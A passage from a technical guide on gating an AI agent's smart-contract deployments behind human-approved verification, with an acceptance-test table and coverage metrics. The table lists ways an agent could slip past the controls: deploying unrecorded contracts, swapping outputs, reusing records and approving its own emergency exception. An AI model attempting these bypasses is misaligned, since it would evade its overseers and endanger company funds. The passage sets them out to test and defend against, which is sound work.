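- Two people approve each use, with keys that the agent can't reach. Neither should have an interest in the payment. AgentCity has a similar conflict-of-interest rule, but it lets one senior adjudicator act alone when too few others are available, with an audit afterwards.
- The approval covers one program and one order, which it identifies by their digests, and it expires after 24 hours.
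- The gate publishes the approvers' names, their reason and the source's digest. It also marks the contract as an emergency deployment, so the supplier can decide whether to rely on it. The company archives the source.
- Once the service is back, the rebuilders compile the source and compare the bytes. If they don't match, the gate removes the contract from its list.

The company can put the money in a simple holding contract that people approved earlier, which releases it only after the bytes match. The supplier can then see that the money is there and ship the goods. The company shouldn't rely on the emergency contract to hold the money until the rebuilders have finished, because a malicious contract wouldn't hold it.

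### An acceptance test

*Kettle* pairs each attack it should stop with the check that catches it. A company can test a finished pipeline in a similar way, on a test network with the permissions its agent will have. Each test should start from an honest request that succeeds and change only one thing. Otherwise, a gate that rejected everything would pass most of the tests.

| Action | Required result | What a wrong result reveals |
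|---|---|---|
| Submit an honest request | The contract goes on the list and the treasury pays it | The gate is broken, so its rejections mean nothing |
| Deploy without a record, from the agent's own account | The deployment may succeed, but the treasury doesn't pay | The treasury doesn't check the list, or the agent can write to it |
| Alter one byte of the compiler | The gate receives no acceptable record | The service reports the registered digest without hashing the compiler it runs |
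| Change a compiler setting | The service refuses the request | The agent can choose its own settings |
| Reuse a record, on the same blockchain and on another | Both attempts fail | The gate doesn't mark records as used, or the signatures don't cover the blockchain's identifier |
| Swap the outputs of two requests | The gate rejects both | The record doesn't tie each output to its source |
| Silence the service | Nothing new goes on the list, and somebody receives an alert | The gate lets programs through when it can't check them |
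| Withdraw the compiler, then use a record signed earlier | The gate rejects it | The gate relies on an old copy of the registry |
| Request an emergency deployment as the agent | The gate rejects it | The agent can approve its own exception |

To make the altered compiler, the tester should change one byte in an error message. The compiler will then produce the same bytecode as before, so the rebuilders' outputs will match and only a check on the compiler's digest can expose the change. AgentCity would probably fail this test, because its function for delegating compilation checks that the registry holds a code hash for the service but doesn't compare that hash with the running code.

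Settings need a test because they can change what a program does. Spradlin and colleagues give the example of GCC's -D option, which lets a user replace names in the source and completely change the program's behaviour.

AgentCity's outputs could also be swapped. It computes each compilation's identifier from the agent, the type of operation, the service and the block number, but not from the input. Two compilation requests that an agent sends to the same service in the same block therefore get the same identifier, and nobody can tell from the log which output belongs to which source. Adding the input's digest and a request number to the identifier's computation would fix this. Kettle avoids the problem by using a random number from the requester.

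The company should repeat the tests whenever it changes the registry, upgrades the gate or gives the agent new permissions.

### Measuring how many programs have valid records

Between tests, the company can track one number:

coverage = running programs whose current code matches an unrevoked record ÷ all running programs.

A contract counts as "running" if it can still receive or pay out the company's money. Suppose the company has 400 such contracts and 396 have valid records, so coverage is 99%. When the company withdraws version 2, the 90 affected contracts stop counting as covered, and coverage falls to 306 out of 400, or 76.5%. Once the company has replaced the 75 that it can, coverage rises to 381 out of 400, or about 95%. The other 19 are the 15 unchangeable contracts and the 4 that never had a valid record. Each of those 4 needs an explanation.

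The company should base the total on every contract address that has received its money or appears in its payment software's settings, plus any libraries and proxy implementations those contracts use. The total must not come from the gate's own list, because a contract that bypassed the gate isn't on it.

Google's daily check of its internal servers gathers similar information and finds jobs that people started through the emergency route. Google publishes compliance data internally for other teams to see.

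The company should also calculate coverage by value. If 399 of 400 contracts have valid records but the one without holds half the money, coverage is 99.75% by number of contracts but only 50% by value.
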